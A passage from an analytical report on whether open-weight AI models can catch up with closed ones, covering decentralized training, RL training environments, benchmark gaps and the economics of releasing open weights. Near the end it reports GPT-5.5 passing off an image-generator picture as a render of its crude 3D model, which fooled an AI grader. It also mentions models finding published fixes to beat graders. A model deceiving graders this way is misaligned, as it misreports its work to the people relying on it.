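
An open-weight developer would need something harder to copy, perhaps private data. Xiaomi has data on how people use its devices, and ByteDance has a huge amount of video, though it keeps many of its best models closed. Lambert suggests that open models could win if someone found a way to merge and share specialist models made by different groups, or if the cost of training fell a hundredfold. He considers both speculative, and closed laboratories could probably use cheaper training too.

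It is more plausible that open models will overtake closed ones in a narrow field. Epoch AI expects distillation to save much more when a developer cares about only a few capabilities. A company can also train an open model further on records it would never send to a competitor. Lambert has heard businesses ask for small, cheap models that do one repetitive job well, and he thinks open developers have so far neglected this demand.

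## Whether volunteers' computers can train a frontier model

Chess suits volunteers' computers because each machine can play a game on its own and send back only a record of the game or its result. A thousand machines can therefore play about a thousand times as many games as one. If a volunteer switches off their computer halfway through a game, the project loses only that game.

Pre-training a language model does not divide up this way, because all the chips work on the same weights. Each chip reads a different batch of text and calculates a small change to every weight. The chips then combine their changes and start the next step from identical copies of the model. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*.

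### Two terabytes over a home connection

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes. One full set of changes is then 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A 100-megabit line sends it in

16 × 10<sup>12</sup> / 10<sup>8</sup> = 160,000 seconds

or about 44 hours. In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is about 235,000 training steps. With that many steps, the trillion-weight model would need about 1,200 years for uploads alone.

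The links between machines in a data center carry tens of gigabytes a second, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora*. That is thousands of times as much as a home internet connection carries. Engineers also split the model so that each chip handles only part of it.

A single failed chip can stop an entire training run. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Each time, Meta could replace the faulty part and restart from a saved copy. Home computers drop out far more often, and a project can't make volunteers reconnect them.

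### Exchanging less

The main way round the bandwidth problem is to let each machine train alone for a while. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, gave every worker a copy of the model and its own share of the text. Each worker takes *H* steps by itself and then reports how far its weights have moved. In its simplest form, the update to the shared weights is

*θ*<sub>new</sub> = *θ* − *α* · average of (*θ* − *θ*<sub>r</sub>)

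where *θ* is the shared weights at the start of the round, *θ*<sub>r</sub> is worker *r*'s weights at the end of it, and *α* sets the size of the step. If *α* is 1, the new weights are the average of the workers' weights. With eight workers, the method performed as well as constant synchronization while communicating 500 times less. In the trillion-weight example, that cuts 1,200 years of uploads to about two years and five months.

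The workers' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and they diverge more as more workers join. Epoch AI calculates from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one worker to eight has an effect similar to losing a third of the compute. A rough extrapolation suggests that 10,000 workers would need six times as much compute as a single data center to produce an equally good model, whereas adding volunteers to a chess project causes no such loss.

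Compression reduces the traffic further. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits. Sending every change at two bytes per weight would take 65,536 bits, about 73 times as many. They give a figure of 146 times, which matches a comparison with four bytes per weight. Each machine saves the changes it didn't send and adds them to its next report, so they are only delayed.

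With this compression, the trillion-weight update shrinks to 27 gigabytes and takes 36 minutes to send. If machines exchanged updates every 30 steps, as Lidin and colleagues' did, the uploads would take about 200 days in total, though machines can send some of the data while they calculate. They would also have to download each other's updates, but bandwidth no longer rules the project out.

The leading companies can use these methods too. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Companies have their own reason to spread training out, since it is hard to find enough electricity for the largest runs in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, each far larger than anything volunteers have.

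### Letting remote machines only generate attempts

Reinforcement learning is much closer to what Leela's volunteers did. A remote machine downloads the current model, attempts some problems and sends back the text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is only tens of kilobytes. A central group of machines then uses the scored attempts to update the weights. The remote machines can work with a copy that is a few updates old, so they don't have to stop whenever the weights change.

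Prime Intellect, an American start-up, did this with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model. According to Epoch AI, over 800 machines took part, and generating attempts used four times as much compute as updating the weights. But INTELLECT-2 scored only about the same as QwQ-32B, the Alibaba model it started from, according to a summary on the personal site defi-kai. The run showed that the system worked, but gave little evidence that such training can improve a strong model.

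The approach also gets harder as models grow. Each remote machine must be able to run the model and, for a trillion-weight model, must download another 2 terabytes for every new version unless the organizers compress it. Prime Intellect trained its next model, *INTELLECT-3*, which has over 100 billion weights, in one place.

### The runs so far

The table covers the best-documented attempts to pre-train a model over the internet. The compute column assumes six operations per weight per token, a standard approximation. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25 percent.

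| Run | Weights | Tokens | Machines | Operations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14, with eight H100s each | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience (Nous Research's Psyche network) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | approved participants only | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (Templar) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 17 at a time, with eight B200s each | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 67.1% on MMLU |
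| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 single A100s | 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | stopped after two days |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 over 40 days, mostly home graphics cards | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | close to a data-center run in training loss |

Covenant-72B seems to be the largest finished training run to date. Orion-100B has more weights, but it was trained on a thousandth as much text before Macrocosmos stopped the run to save money. Other claims to the record are even weaker. 0G, a blockchain company, advertises a 107-billion-weight system but calls it a training framework. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-weight model on four machines.

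Covenant-72B was a technical success. Its machines calculated for 20 minutes at a time and then took 70 seconds to exchange updates. INTELLECT-1 had taken over eight minutes to do this for a model a seventh of the size. Covenant-72B was trained on about half as much text as Meta's Llama 2 70B, but scored higher on MMLU, 67.1 to 65.6 percent. It scored lower on several other tests.

But Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, 32 months before Covenant-72B came out. *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024. In 2026, the best open-weight models from companies were about three months behind the frontier.

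Covenant's participants also weren't volunteers in the way that contributors to chess projects were. The project ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing compute, and each participant needed eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues give imply roughly 1,900 hours of training, so renting the machines whose work the run used would have cost about $1.6 million. In a more typical volunteer effort in 2021, people with consumer hardware took 22 days to finish a run that would have taken eight V100 chips over three months, according to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026). Their combined hardware therefore did the work of about 33 V100s.

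### How far behind the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs. Since 2020, the compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted this would happen this decade, because someone would have to supply the computers.

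Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, is the largest project of this kind. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. If all of that could have gone into training a model for 100 days, the total would have been about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, similar to the total used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's network is much bigger. Its equipment is worth about $30 billion, which is enough money to buy the AI chips for a frontier run. But Bitcoin miners expect to earn money, so the size of their network is poor evidence of how much computing people would donate.

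The 20-fold annual growth rate already looks doubtful. The growth started from tiny experiments, and Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience. No larger finished run seems to have appeared in the nine months since, though growth at that rate would have produced one about nine times as large. After Covenant's developers left Bittensor, their successors announced a trillion-weight run, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). By August, the successors had released a model with 8.6 billion weights.

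Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which makes the target somewhat lower. That many operations is still about 210 times Covenant-72B's total, and would cost around $340 million at Covenant's rental prices. It would also be enough only for a developer with Anthropic's methods.

### Home hardware

In a run like Covenant-72B, every participant must hold the whole model, so the machine with the least memory limits the model's size. Training takes much more memory than storing the weights, because the software keeps several extra numbers for each weight. At a typical 16 bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model needs 16 terabytes, while a good home graphics card has 24 to 32 gigabytes.

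Pluralis and Macrocosmos therefore gave each machine only a few of the model's layers. Each machine runs a piece of text through its layers and sends the results to a machine holding the next ones. This suits large models, because doubling a model's width doubles the data passing between layers but quadruples the calculation, so the machines spend proportionally less time communicating. Both projects also compressed the data heavily, Macrocosmos by a factor of 64.

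Avraham and colleagues, who built the Pluralis system, report that it used its chips' computing power 63 percent as efficiently as a data center would have. It kept training as computers joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run is the best evidence so far that ordinary people's computers can train a language model from scratch. The system processed about 170,000 tokens a second, performing 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations each second. At that speed, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 360 years. Finishing in 100 days would require about 1,300 networks of the same size.

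Electricity would be affordable for each volunteer but expensive in total. A home graphics card that draws 400 watts uses 960 kilowatt-hours in 100 days, which costs about $150 at 16 cents per kilowatt-hour. If each card performs 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> useful operations a second, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time would take about 190,000 cards and use about $30 million of electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts but does nearly seven times as much work per second, so it uses about a quarter as much energy for the same calculation. Using volunteers' computers would therefore save the organizers money but raise the total cost.

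### Faulty and hostile participants

Fishtest can discard games from a suspicious machine without affecting the other games, but in pre-training, a bad update goes into weights that everyone shares, and later steps build on it. When Macrocosmos opened training of a 15-billion-weight model to the public in June 2025, overload and deliberate attacks brought the run down almost immediately. The company rented all the machines for Orion-100B.

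Covenant's organizers checked updates before using them. A validator measured how well the model predicted a small sample of text with and without a participant's update. Participants lost points if their update helped more with text assigned to others than with their own, because they had probably copied someone else's work. The system also scaled down unusually large updates so that no participant could dominate the average. In a typical round, about 24 participants submitted updates and the system used 17.

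These checks seem to have worked, but they bring back some central control. Templar reported that its validators had stability problems during the run. Pluralis let anyone contribute calculations but allowed only its own machines to average the weights, because a stranger who dropped out at that point would have disrupted everyone.

### A competition more like Fishtest

The successors to Covenant's team avoided shared updates. In Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, contributors each download the current best version of the model, train it however they like and submit the result. An evaluator tests both versions on the same passages and accepts the new one only if it predicts them better by a set margin, with a statistical test to rule out luck. Over 70 days in 2026, the evaluator made 2,163 of these comparisons and accepted a new best version 203 times.

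The final model scored 75.3 percent on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B, though it has less than an eighth as many weights. Better data or distillation may explain part of the lead, since contributors could use anything. Dendrite Holdings does not say what was in the 12 datasets used in the competition, or whether anyone checked them for benchmark questions.

The competition has two weaknesses as a way to build a frontier model, and Fishtest shares neither. When two contributors retrain the same model, they produce different weights and only one set can become champion, so the other contributor's computing is largely wasted, whereas Stockfish can usually keep both changes when two programmers improve different parts of it. Each contributor to the competition must also be able to train the whole model alone, which keeps the model small.

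### Running the finished model

Stockfish runs on a laptop, so everyone who helps to build it can use and test the result. A trillion-weight model takes 2 terabytes of memory to load. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two cuts this to 500 gigabytes, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy, but that would still fill about 20 home graphics cards. A machine with eight B200 GPUs could hold this smaller version, and rents for about $36,000 a month. Hosting companies can charge individual users very little because one machine serves many people at once, but someone who wants to run the model privately has to pay for the whole machine.

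Volunteers can run a model together, as BigScience's *Petals* does by spreading the model's layers over many people's computers. Petals produces up to six tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight model and up to four with a 180-billion-weight one. That is fast enough for a chat, but a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before answering would take almost an hour at six tokens a second.

### Where donated computing still helps

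Generating and testing attempts is the part of the chess volunteers' work that carries over best, provided each machine can run the model. Distributed machines can also adapt a model pre-trained by someone else. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that a version trained on 24 machines across the internet beat the version the company trained in a data center. But Nous had planned to start such work from a 36-billion-weight model by ByteDance, according to its earlier announcement, *The Next Phase of Psyche*. Prime Intellect, too, now runs a cloud platform for customizing existing open models. SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026) reports that the company raised the money for this platform in July.

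For pre-training, one large donation of computing achieves much more than many small ones. In September the nonprofit project Marin began training a 535-billion-weight model on computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The model uses 23 billion weights per token and was due to be trained on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December, which comes to about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, five times Covenant-72B's total. Public supercomputers are another possibility. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pre-training at the trillion-weight scale on one, where the connections between machines were still a bottleneck.

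Volunteers' computers have not so far replaced a company's budget. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Amazon all trained their leading open-weight models on their own clusters, and used no volunteers' computers for pre-training.

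## Where the training signal comes from in chess and in general work

Extra computing power improves an AI model only if the model has something to practice on and a way to tell its good attempts from its bad ones. The rules of chess provide both. A program that applies them simulates the game perfectly, and every game ends in an indisputable result. AlphaZero could therefore generate its own practice games, and Stockfish's volunteers can detect an improvement of less than one Elo point.

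Self-play also keeps the practice at the right level. A program that plays itself always faces an opponent of its own strength, so nobody has to supply harder exercises as it improves.

Other work lacks some or all of this. Mathematics comes closest to chess, because software can compare an answer with the known one or check each step of a formal proof. Programming is nearly as convenient, since a computer can run tests on a program, but the tests rarely cover everything that matters. A researcher told Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people about AI training for Epoch AI's newsletter, that many solutions may pass the tests, but some are better designed than others. An expert has to judge a legal memo, and two experts may disagree. Projects such as developing a drug or designing software that other people will maintain are furthest from chess, because their outcomes take months or years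 to appear.

Without an exact and cheap score, it is also hard to tell whether a change has improved a model. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, such as product animations and floor plans, half of which took a professional more than 11.5 hours. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three people compare each AI result with the professional's. If a model succeeds at a share *p* of *n* projects, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about

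1.96 · √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.158, a score that one model reached in 2026, and *n* = 240 projects for each version, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two versions is 6.5 percentage points. Detecting an improvement of one point would take about 10,000 projects for each version. Running both versions on the same projects would reduce that number, but it would still be far more than people could grade for every small change.

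### Making work more like a game

Part of AI development resembles chess, because models can learn by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program scores their attempts. OpenAI's o1 learned this way from mathematics and programming problems, and developers have since extended the method to tasks that take many steps and use several pieces of software.

These attempts take place in a training environment, which consists of the actions available to the model, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the files, programs or simulated websites that respond to them. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the environment is a copy of a spreadsheet program, the instruction is to make a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference answer. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks.

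The tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard, because common training methods learn by comparing several attempts at the same task. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare. For a model that succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − *p*<sup>*n*</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With eight attempts, this probability is 99 percent when *p* is one half but only 15 percent when *p* is 2 percent. Making 64 attempts raises the second figure to 73 percent but takes eight times as much compute. The people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, and one might drop a task once the model solved it about 70 percent of the time. Developers therefore need a constant supply of harder tasks as their models improve.

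Training on general work also needs graders that a model can't fool. A chess program can only get the score for a win by winning, but a model asked to fix a bug may find the solution online or look up a later version of the code that already has the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to such tricks as the most important mark of quality.

Programming tasks are the easiest to produce in bulk. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes SWE-rebench, a public project that starts with about 450,000 proposed changes to 30,000 code repositories on GitHub. Its software picks out changes that came with tests, restores each program to its earlier state and runs the tests with and without the change. A change becomes a task only if at least one test fails without it, every failing test passes with it, and no other test breaks. This leaves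 21,336 tasks, just under 5 percent of the proposed changes. Other software creates tasks by planting bugs in working programs. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 programming tasks taken from GitHub.

### Who builds environments and what they cost

More than 35 companies were selling training environments by January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel, and most had fewer than 20 employees. Larger data companies such as Surge and Mercor recruit doctors, lawyers and accountants to write tasks and marking criteria. AI laboratories also build their own environments, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

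The prices below come from Kourabi and Patel and from Barber and Denain, and date from around the start of 2026.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing used to train on one task | $2,400 |
| Contract with an environment company | often six or seven figures a quarter |
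| Exclusive rights | four to five times the shared price |

At these prices, 24,667 tasks would cost between $5 million and $49 million. DeepSeek avoided most of that expense because programmers had already published the raw material.

Nobody outside the companies knows how large the market for environments is. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the next year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* put Anthropic's annual spending with coding and computer-use suppliers at tens of millions of dollars, although it expected rapid growth. The data companies' revenues are more consistent with a large market. Dataconomy reported $1.2 billion for Surge in 2024, and the interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* thought that Mercor's annualized revenue had doubled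 to $2 billion in about four months. However, both companies also sell other kinds of training data. Even $1 billion is small compared with the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research in 2026.

### Buying what the leaders have already paid for

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks this market helps explain how open-weight developers have kept up. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) argued in April that a few American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments, and that followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. He thought commentators who credited distillation for the followers' progress had overlooked this. Exclusive rights to an environment cost four or five times as much as shared access, which suggests how large the discount could be.

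Lambert expects followers to find this harder as the leaders move into accounting, law and healthcare. Programmers have put a vast amount of their work online, while legal files and medical records are mostly private. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* had predicted "large gaps in performance" in such fields. The owners of professional software can also choose whom to help. Anthropic has worked with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI with Shopify and Stripe. Google has made it harder for outsiders to collect the Gmail data they would need to build a realistic copy.

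The evidence that followers relied on bought environments is mixed. Kourabi and Patel believed that Surge was selling to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that such access "played a huge part" in improving two of the companies' 2025 models. But when Lambert visited Chinese laboratories in April 2026, he was surprised by how little outside data they seemed to use. bayesiansapien's *Lambert* (2026), a summary of his travel notes, describes their approach as "build-not-buy". By July, according to Lambert and Brand in *Open models recap*, new data companies were appearing in China and the laboratories wanted to buy more. Brand, who had also been on the April trip, warned against relying too much on what the laboratories had told them.

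If those conversations were accurate, purchases explain less of the catch-up before the summer of 2026 than Lambert's April article implies. In that case, the Chinese developers must have built many good environments themselves, so it is also less obvious that specialized fields will stop them. Lambert said in July that he had expected the gap between open and closed models to grow, but that it seemed to be shrinking.

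### Learning from customers

The leading companies also get practice material from records of how people use their products. A record of a programming session shows what the customer wanted, where the model went wrong and whether the customer kept its work. The companies can turn these records into new tasks or train directly on the best ones.

Kourabi and Patel say this kind of data let Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming tools, post-train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources. Google could learn even more from the hundreds of millions of people who use its documents and spreadsheets, but Kourabi and Patel thought internal politics had so far held it back. These examples suggest that usage records are valuable, especially in programming, but no AI company seems to have published how much they improve a leading model.

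Companies can't train on all of these records. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised business customers not to train on their data by default, and people who use the chat applications can opt out, so much of the most useful professional material is unavailable. The records also lack a reliable score, since a lawyer who accepts a memo today may find a mistake in it next month.

Open-weight developers see less of this material. When people download a model or rent it from a hosting company, its developer normally learns nothing about how they use it. Moonshot and Z.ai get some records from the programming subscriptions they sell. Brand pointed out that having few customers also leaves these companies more computing power for training.

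### Where open models trail most

If followers keep up because they have a cheap, exact score, open-weight models should trail closed ones least in fields where software can check the answers. In programming, for example, a follower can build practice tasks from public code and cheaply test every change to its training. Open-weight models should trail most in fields like law, where software can't check the answers and each task requires an expert, because the leaders can afford more experts.

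One can also argue the opposite. Automatic scoring lets developers train a model more by using more computing power, and the leaders have far more of it. In fields without automatic scoring, the leaders' extra chips may sit idle because there aren't enough good training tasks, so followers could stay close.

A rough check comes from November 2026 results on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) and two tests by Artificial Analysis. Mercor lists only the five best models on each test, so a missing model may have scored lower or not been tested.

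| Work | How it is scored | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in nine programming languages | automatic tests | Claude Opus 5, 96.2% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 98.2% |
| Fixing bugs, 50 newly written tasks | automatic tests | Claude Opus 5, 82.0% | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 83.3% |
| Customer support at a bank | automatic check of the outcome | Gemini 4 Argon, 58.1% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 59.8% |
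| Rebuilding whole programs | automatic tests | Claude Opus 5.5, 20.0% | none in the top five (fifth place: 6.3%) |
| Office work in 44 occupations | blind comparison of pairs | Claude Opus 5.5, 1866 Elo | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 1856 Elo |
| Legal work | two AI judges | Gemini 4 Argon, 27.1% | Muse Spark Open, 25.0% |
| Legal work, with a check for false statements | three AI judges | Astra for Law 6.2, 20.8% | none known in the top 15 |

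In the first three rows, open models match the best closed ones or lead slightly, as predicted. The fourth row doesn't fit the prediction, because no open model made the top five at rebuilding a program from its documentation. That task is as easy to check as fixing a bug but much harder to do. Open models also trailed far behind on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs. An automatic score evidently helps followers most on the kinds of task that developers have worked on for some time.

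Results on published office tasks seem to count against the prediction, but the gap between open and closed models appears to be wider on new tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is only 10 Elo points behind the leader, so it should win about 49 percent of comparisons between the two. OpenAI has published the benchmark's tasks, so developers could train on them, but Mercor has written 132 new tasks of the same kind. On the original tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 86.7 percent, against 88.3 for the best closed model. On the new ones, the best closed model scored 76.4 percent and the fifth-best 68.7, and DeepSeek was not in the top five. Unless Mercor left DeepSeek out, the gap grew from 1.6 points to at least 7.7.

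Programming showed a similar pattern. V4.1 Flash scored 3 points higher than Claude Sonnet 5.5 on published questions about how large programs work, which graders mark partly against written criteria, but 8 points lower on 50 new questions. In bug fixing, where tests determine the score, V4.1 Flash did almost equally well on new and published tasks. These results fit the prediction, but with 50 tasks, each score has a margin of error of 10 points or more.

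### How the grader changes the result in law

Lambert's forecast should be easiest to confirm in law, but the Vals AI result contradicts it. The test uses 120 private tasks from Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers. Meta returned to open weights in October, according to Interconnects, and its Muse Spark Open trailed the best closed model by 2 points, less than the error on either score. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model on general indexes, scored only 5 percent.

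The scoring rule exaggerates small differences, because a task counts only if the work meets every criterion. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3 percent of the individual criteria but completed only 27.1 percent of the tasks. If the criteria were independent, that would imply about 35 criteria per task, since 0.963<sup>35</sup> is about 0.27. A model that met 94.6 percent of the criteria would then complete about 14 percent of the tasks (0.946<sup>35</sup>). GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6 percent and completed 16.3 percent, so a difference of 1.7 percentage points in criteria met can lower the score by about 40 percent.

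Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* also uses 120 private Harvey tasks but gives no credit for work that contains a serious false statement, and its ranking is completely different. GPT-6.2 Astra leads the general models with 15 percent, and only Astra for Law, a specialized version, scores higher. Muse Spark 1.3, a Meta model, met 96 percent of the criteria but made 1.68 serious false statements per task, compared with 0.06 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Muse Spark Open may have the same weakness, though its score is not in the top 15. Two referees would always agree on who won a chess game, but whether open models have caught up in legal work depends on what the grader checks.

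Mercor's lists for accounting and medicine are too short to show how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. They include no open-weight models, and the fifth-placed model is only 4.4 points behind the first in accounting and 3.1 points behind in one medical test. Open-weight models could be just below the listed models or far behind them.

### No open model on the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index would be the best test of the prediction, because its projects are varied and only people can judge the results reliably. But its leaderboard includes no open-weight models. The best score was 2.5 percent when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. An open model six months behind would have missed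 most of that rise, but nobody has published a result that shows whether any open model did.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent that opened each file and inspected it as a client would. It tuned the agent to agree with people on older models, then tried it on newer ones:

| Model | Success rate according to people | Success rate according to the AI judge |
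|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge mostly ranked the models in the right order, so it could still help to compare them, but it would be dangerous to train on its scores. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce a realistic picture from its 3D model. The 3D model was crude, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A person who opens the 3D file sees the deception at once. If the judge doesn't open the file, training on its scores would teach a model to cheat more often.

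The published results therefore support only a weak form of the prediction. Open models come closest to closed ones on familiar tasks with public examples and automatic tests, and seem less dependable on new tasks that need judgment. The large gap that Lambert expected in professional work may exist, but the tests so far are too few and too inconsistent to show it.

### A limit in chess but not in general work

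Chess also differs from general work in that there seems to be a limit to how well anyone can play, which helps followers. Most experts believe perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. AlphaZero and Stockfish drew most of their games, and engine tournaments now use lopsided openings to get more decisive results.

Suppose a perfect player draws 95 percent of its games against a follower and wins the rest. It scores 0.05 + 0.95/2 = 52.5 percent, which is a lead of only 17 Elo points. If the follower improves enough to draw 99 percent, the lead falls to about 3 points. The leader cannot get further ahead in games from normal openings, however much it spends.

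Because perfect play sets an upper limit, the gap in ability between two engines can shrink even if the follower stays equally far behind in time. If both engines halve their distance from perfect play every year and the follower is six months behind, the follower is always √2, or about 1.41, times as far from perfect play as the leader. When the leader is 100 points short of perfect, the follower is about 41 points behind it. Three years later, the leader is 12.5 points short and the follower is only about 5 points behind, still with a six-month lag. The limit makes it easier for several engines to end up nearly level, but it doesn't explain how Stockfish passed AlphaZero.

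Individual AI tests have limits of this kind. On the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics competition, Mercor lists DeepSeek's open V4 Flash at 100 percent, the same score as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Some jobs have limits too. Once an expense report is correct, a stronger model can't improve it. Brand thinks the best open and closed models are already good enough for many programming tasks, but expects closed models to dominate the search for new proofs and drugs for a long time.

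General capability has no known limit. The Interconnects essay gave open models a small chance of winning in absolute performance, and only if they made a breakthrough that the leaders didn't learn about or if progress stalled. Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index shows no sign of a stall. It was more than sixteen times the best score of a year earlier, and the model still failed at more than half the projects, so there is still room to improve.

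## Who pays for open-weight models and how rivalry moves the gap

DeepMind had little reason to keep improving AlphaZero after publishing the method. Chess engines earn very little for a company owned by Google. ChessBase charged about €100 for Fat Fritz 2, so even 100,000 sales would have brought in only about €10 million. DeepMind never sold AlphaZero or entered it in an engine tournament. Its researchers moved on to other problems, such as the shapes of proteins, so the open engines were trying to catch up with a program that had stopped improving.

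OpenAI and Anthropic earn tens of billions of dollars a year by selling access to their models, and much of that income depends on staying ahead. If either stopped improving its models, its customers could move to the other. Open-weight developers also have to keep spending to stay close to the closed models, but they give their models away. The next open-weight model will appear only if a company decides to pay for it and publish it.

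### What a company gains by giving weights away

Chinese developers began publishing weights mainly for practical reasons, according to Interconnects. They needed people, especially programmers in Silicon Valley, to try their models and report back.

Moonshot also lacks chips. Within days of announcing Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them all. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that publishing a model's weights lets a company reach customers using computing capacity that others have paid for.

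A company that hosts an open-weight model has no training costs to recover, so it can undercut the developer. Moonshot addresses this through its licence. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* reports that a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot to host K3. Some smaller hosts have accepted a revenue share. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) reports that Moonshot was asking the three companies for up to 30 percent of their income from K3, though the talks were at an early stage in August. At K3's list price of $15 per million output tokens, a 30 percent share would give Moonshot $4.50 per million without supplying any chips.

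Nvidia makes money when other companies run models, whoever developed them. Axios describes Nvidia's growing family of open Nemotron models as a bet that customizable AI will increase demand for its chips and software. If a customer has $100 to spend on AI and $60 goes to the model's developer, $40 is left for the supplier of the computers. If the model is free, the customer can spend all $100 on computers. Nvidia can easily afford to fund free models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) puts the company's revenue at $82 billion for the quarter ending in April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier.

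Amazon, which released Ergo in December, can gain in the same way because its cloud business rents out computers. Its interests are more mixed than Nvidia's in this example, because it also owns stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, and a strong free model could make those stakes less valuable.

A cheap open model can also weaken rivals that earn their money by selling access to their models. Alibaba charges overseas customers $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8 (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Those are 40 and 24 percent, respectively, of Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5 (Zhu, 2026, *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源*). Alibaba also earns money from online shops and a cloud business, while Anthropic depends on its models.

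The Chinese government supports open releases. In July 2026, the same week that Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping committed China's AI industry to open source in a speech in Shanghai. This was the first known public comment on the subject by a senior Chinese leader, according to Interconnects, which compares the policy to China's approach to cars and solar panels, where companies spread the product first and looked for profits later. Local and central authorities also help pay for computing, and state-backed institutions joined DeepSeek's funding round of nearly $16 billion in October, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

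### Investors cover most of the cost

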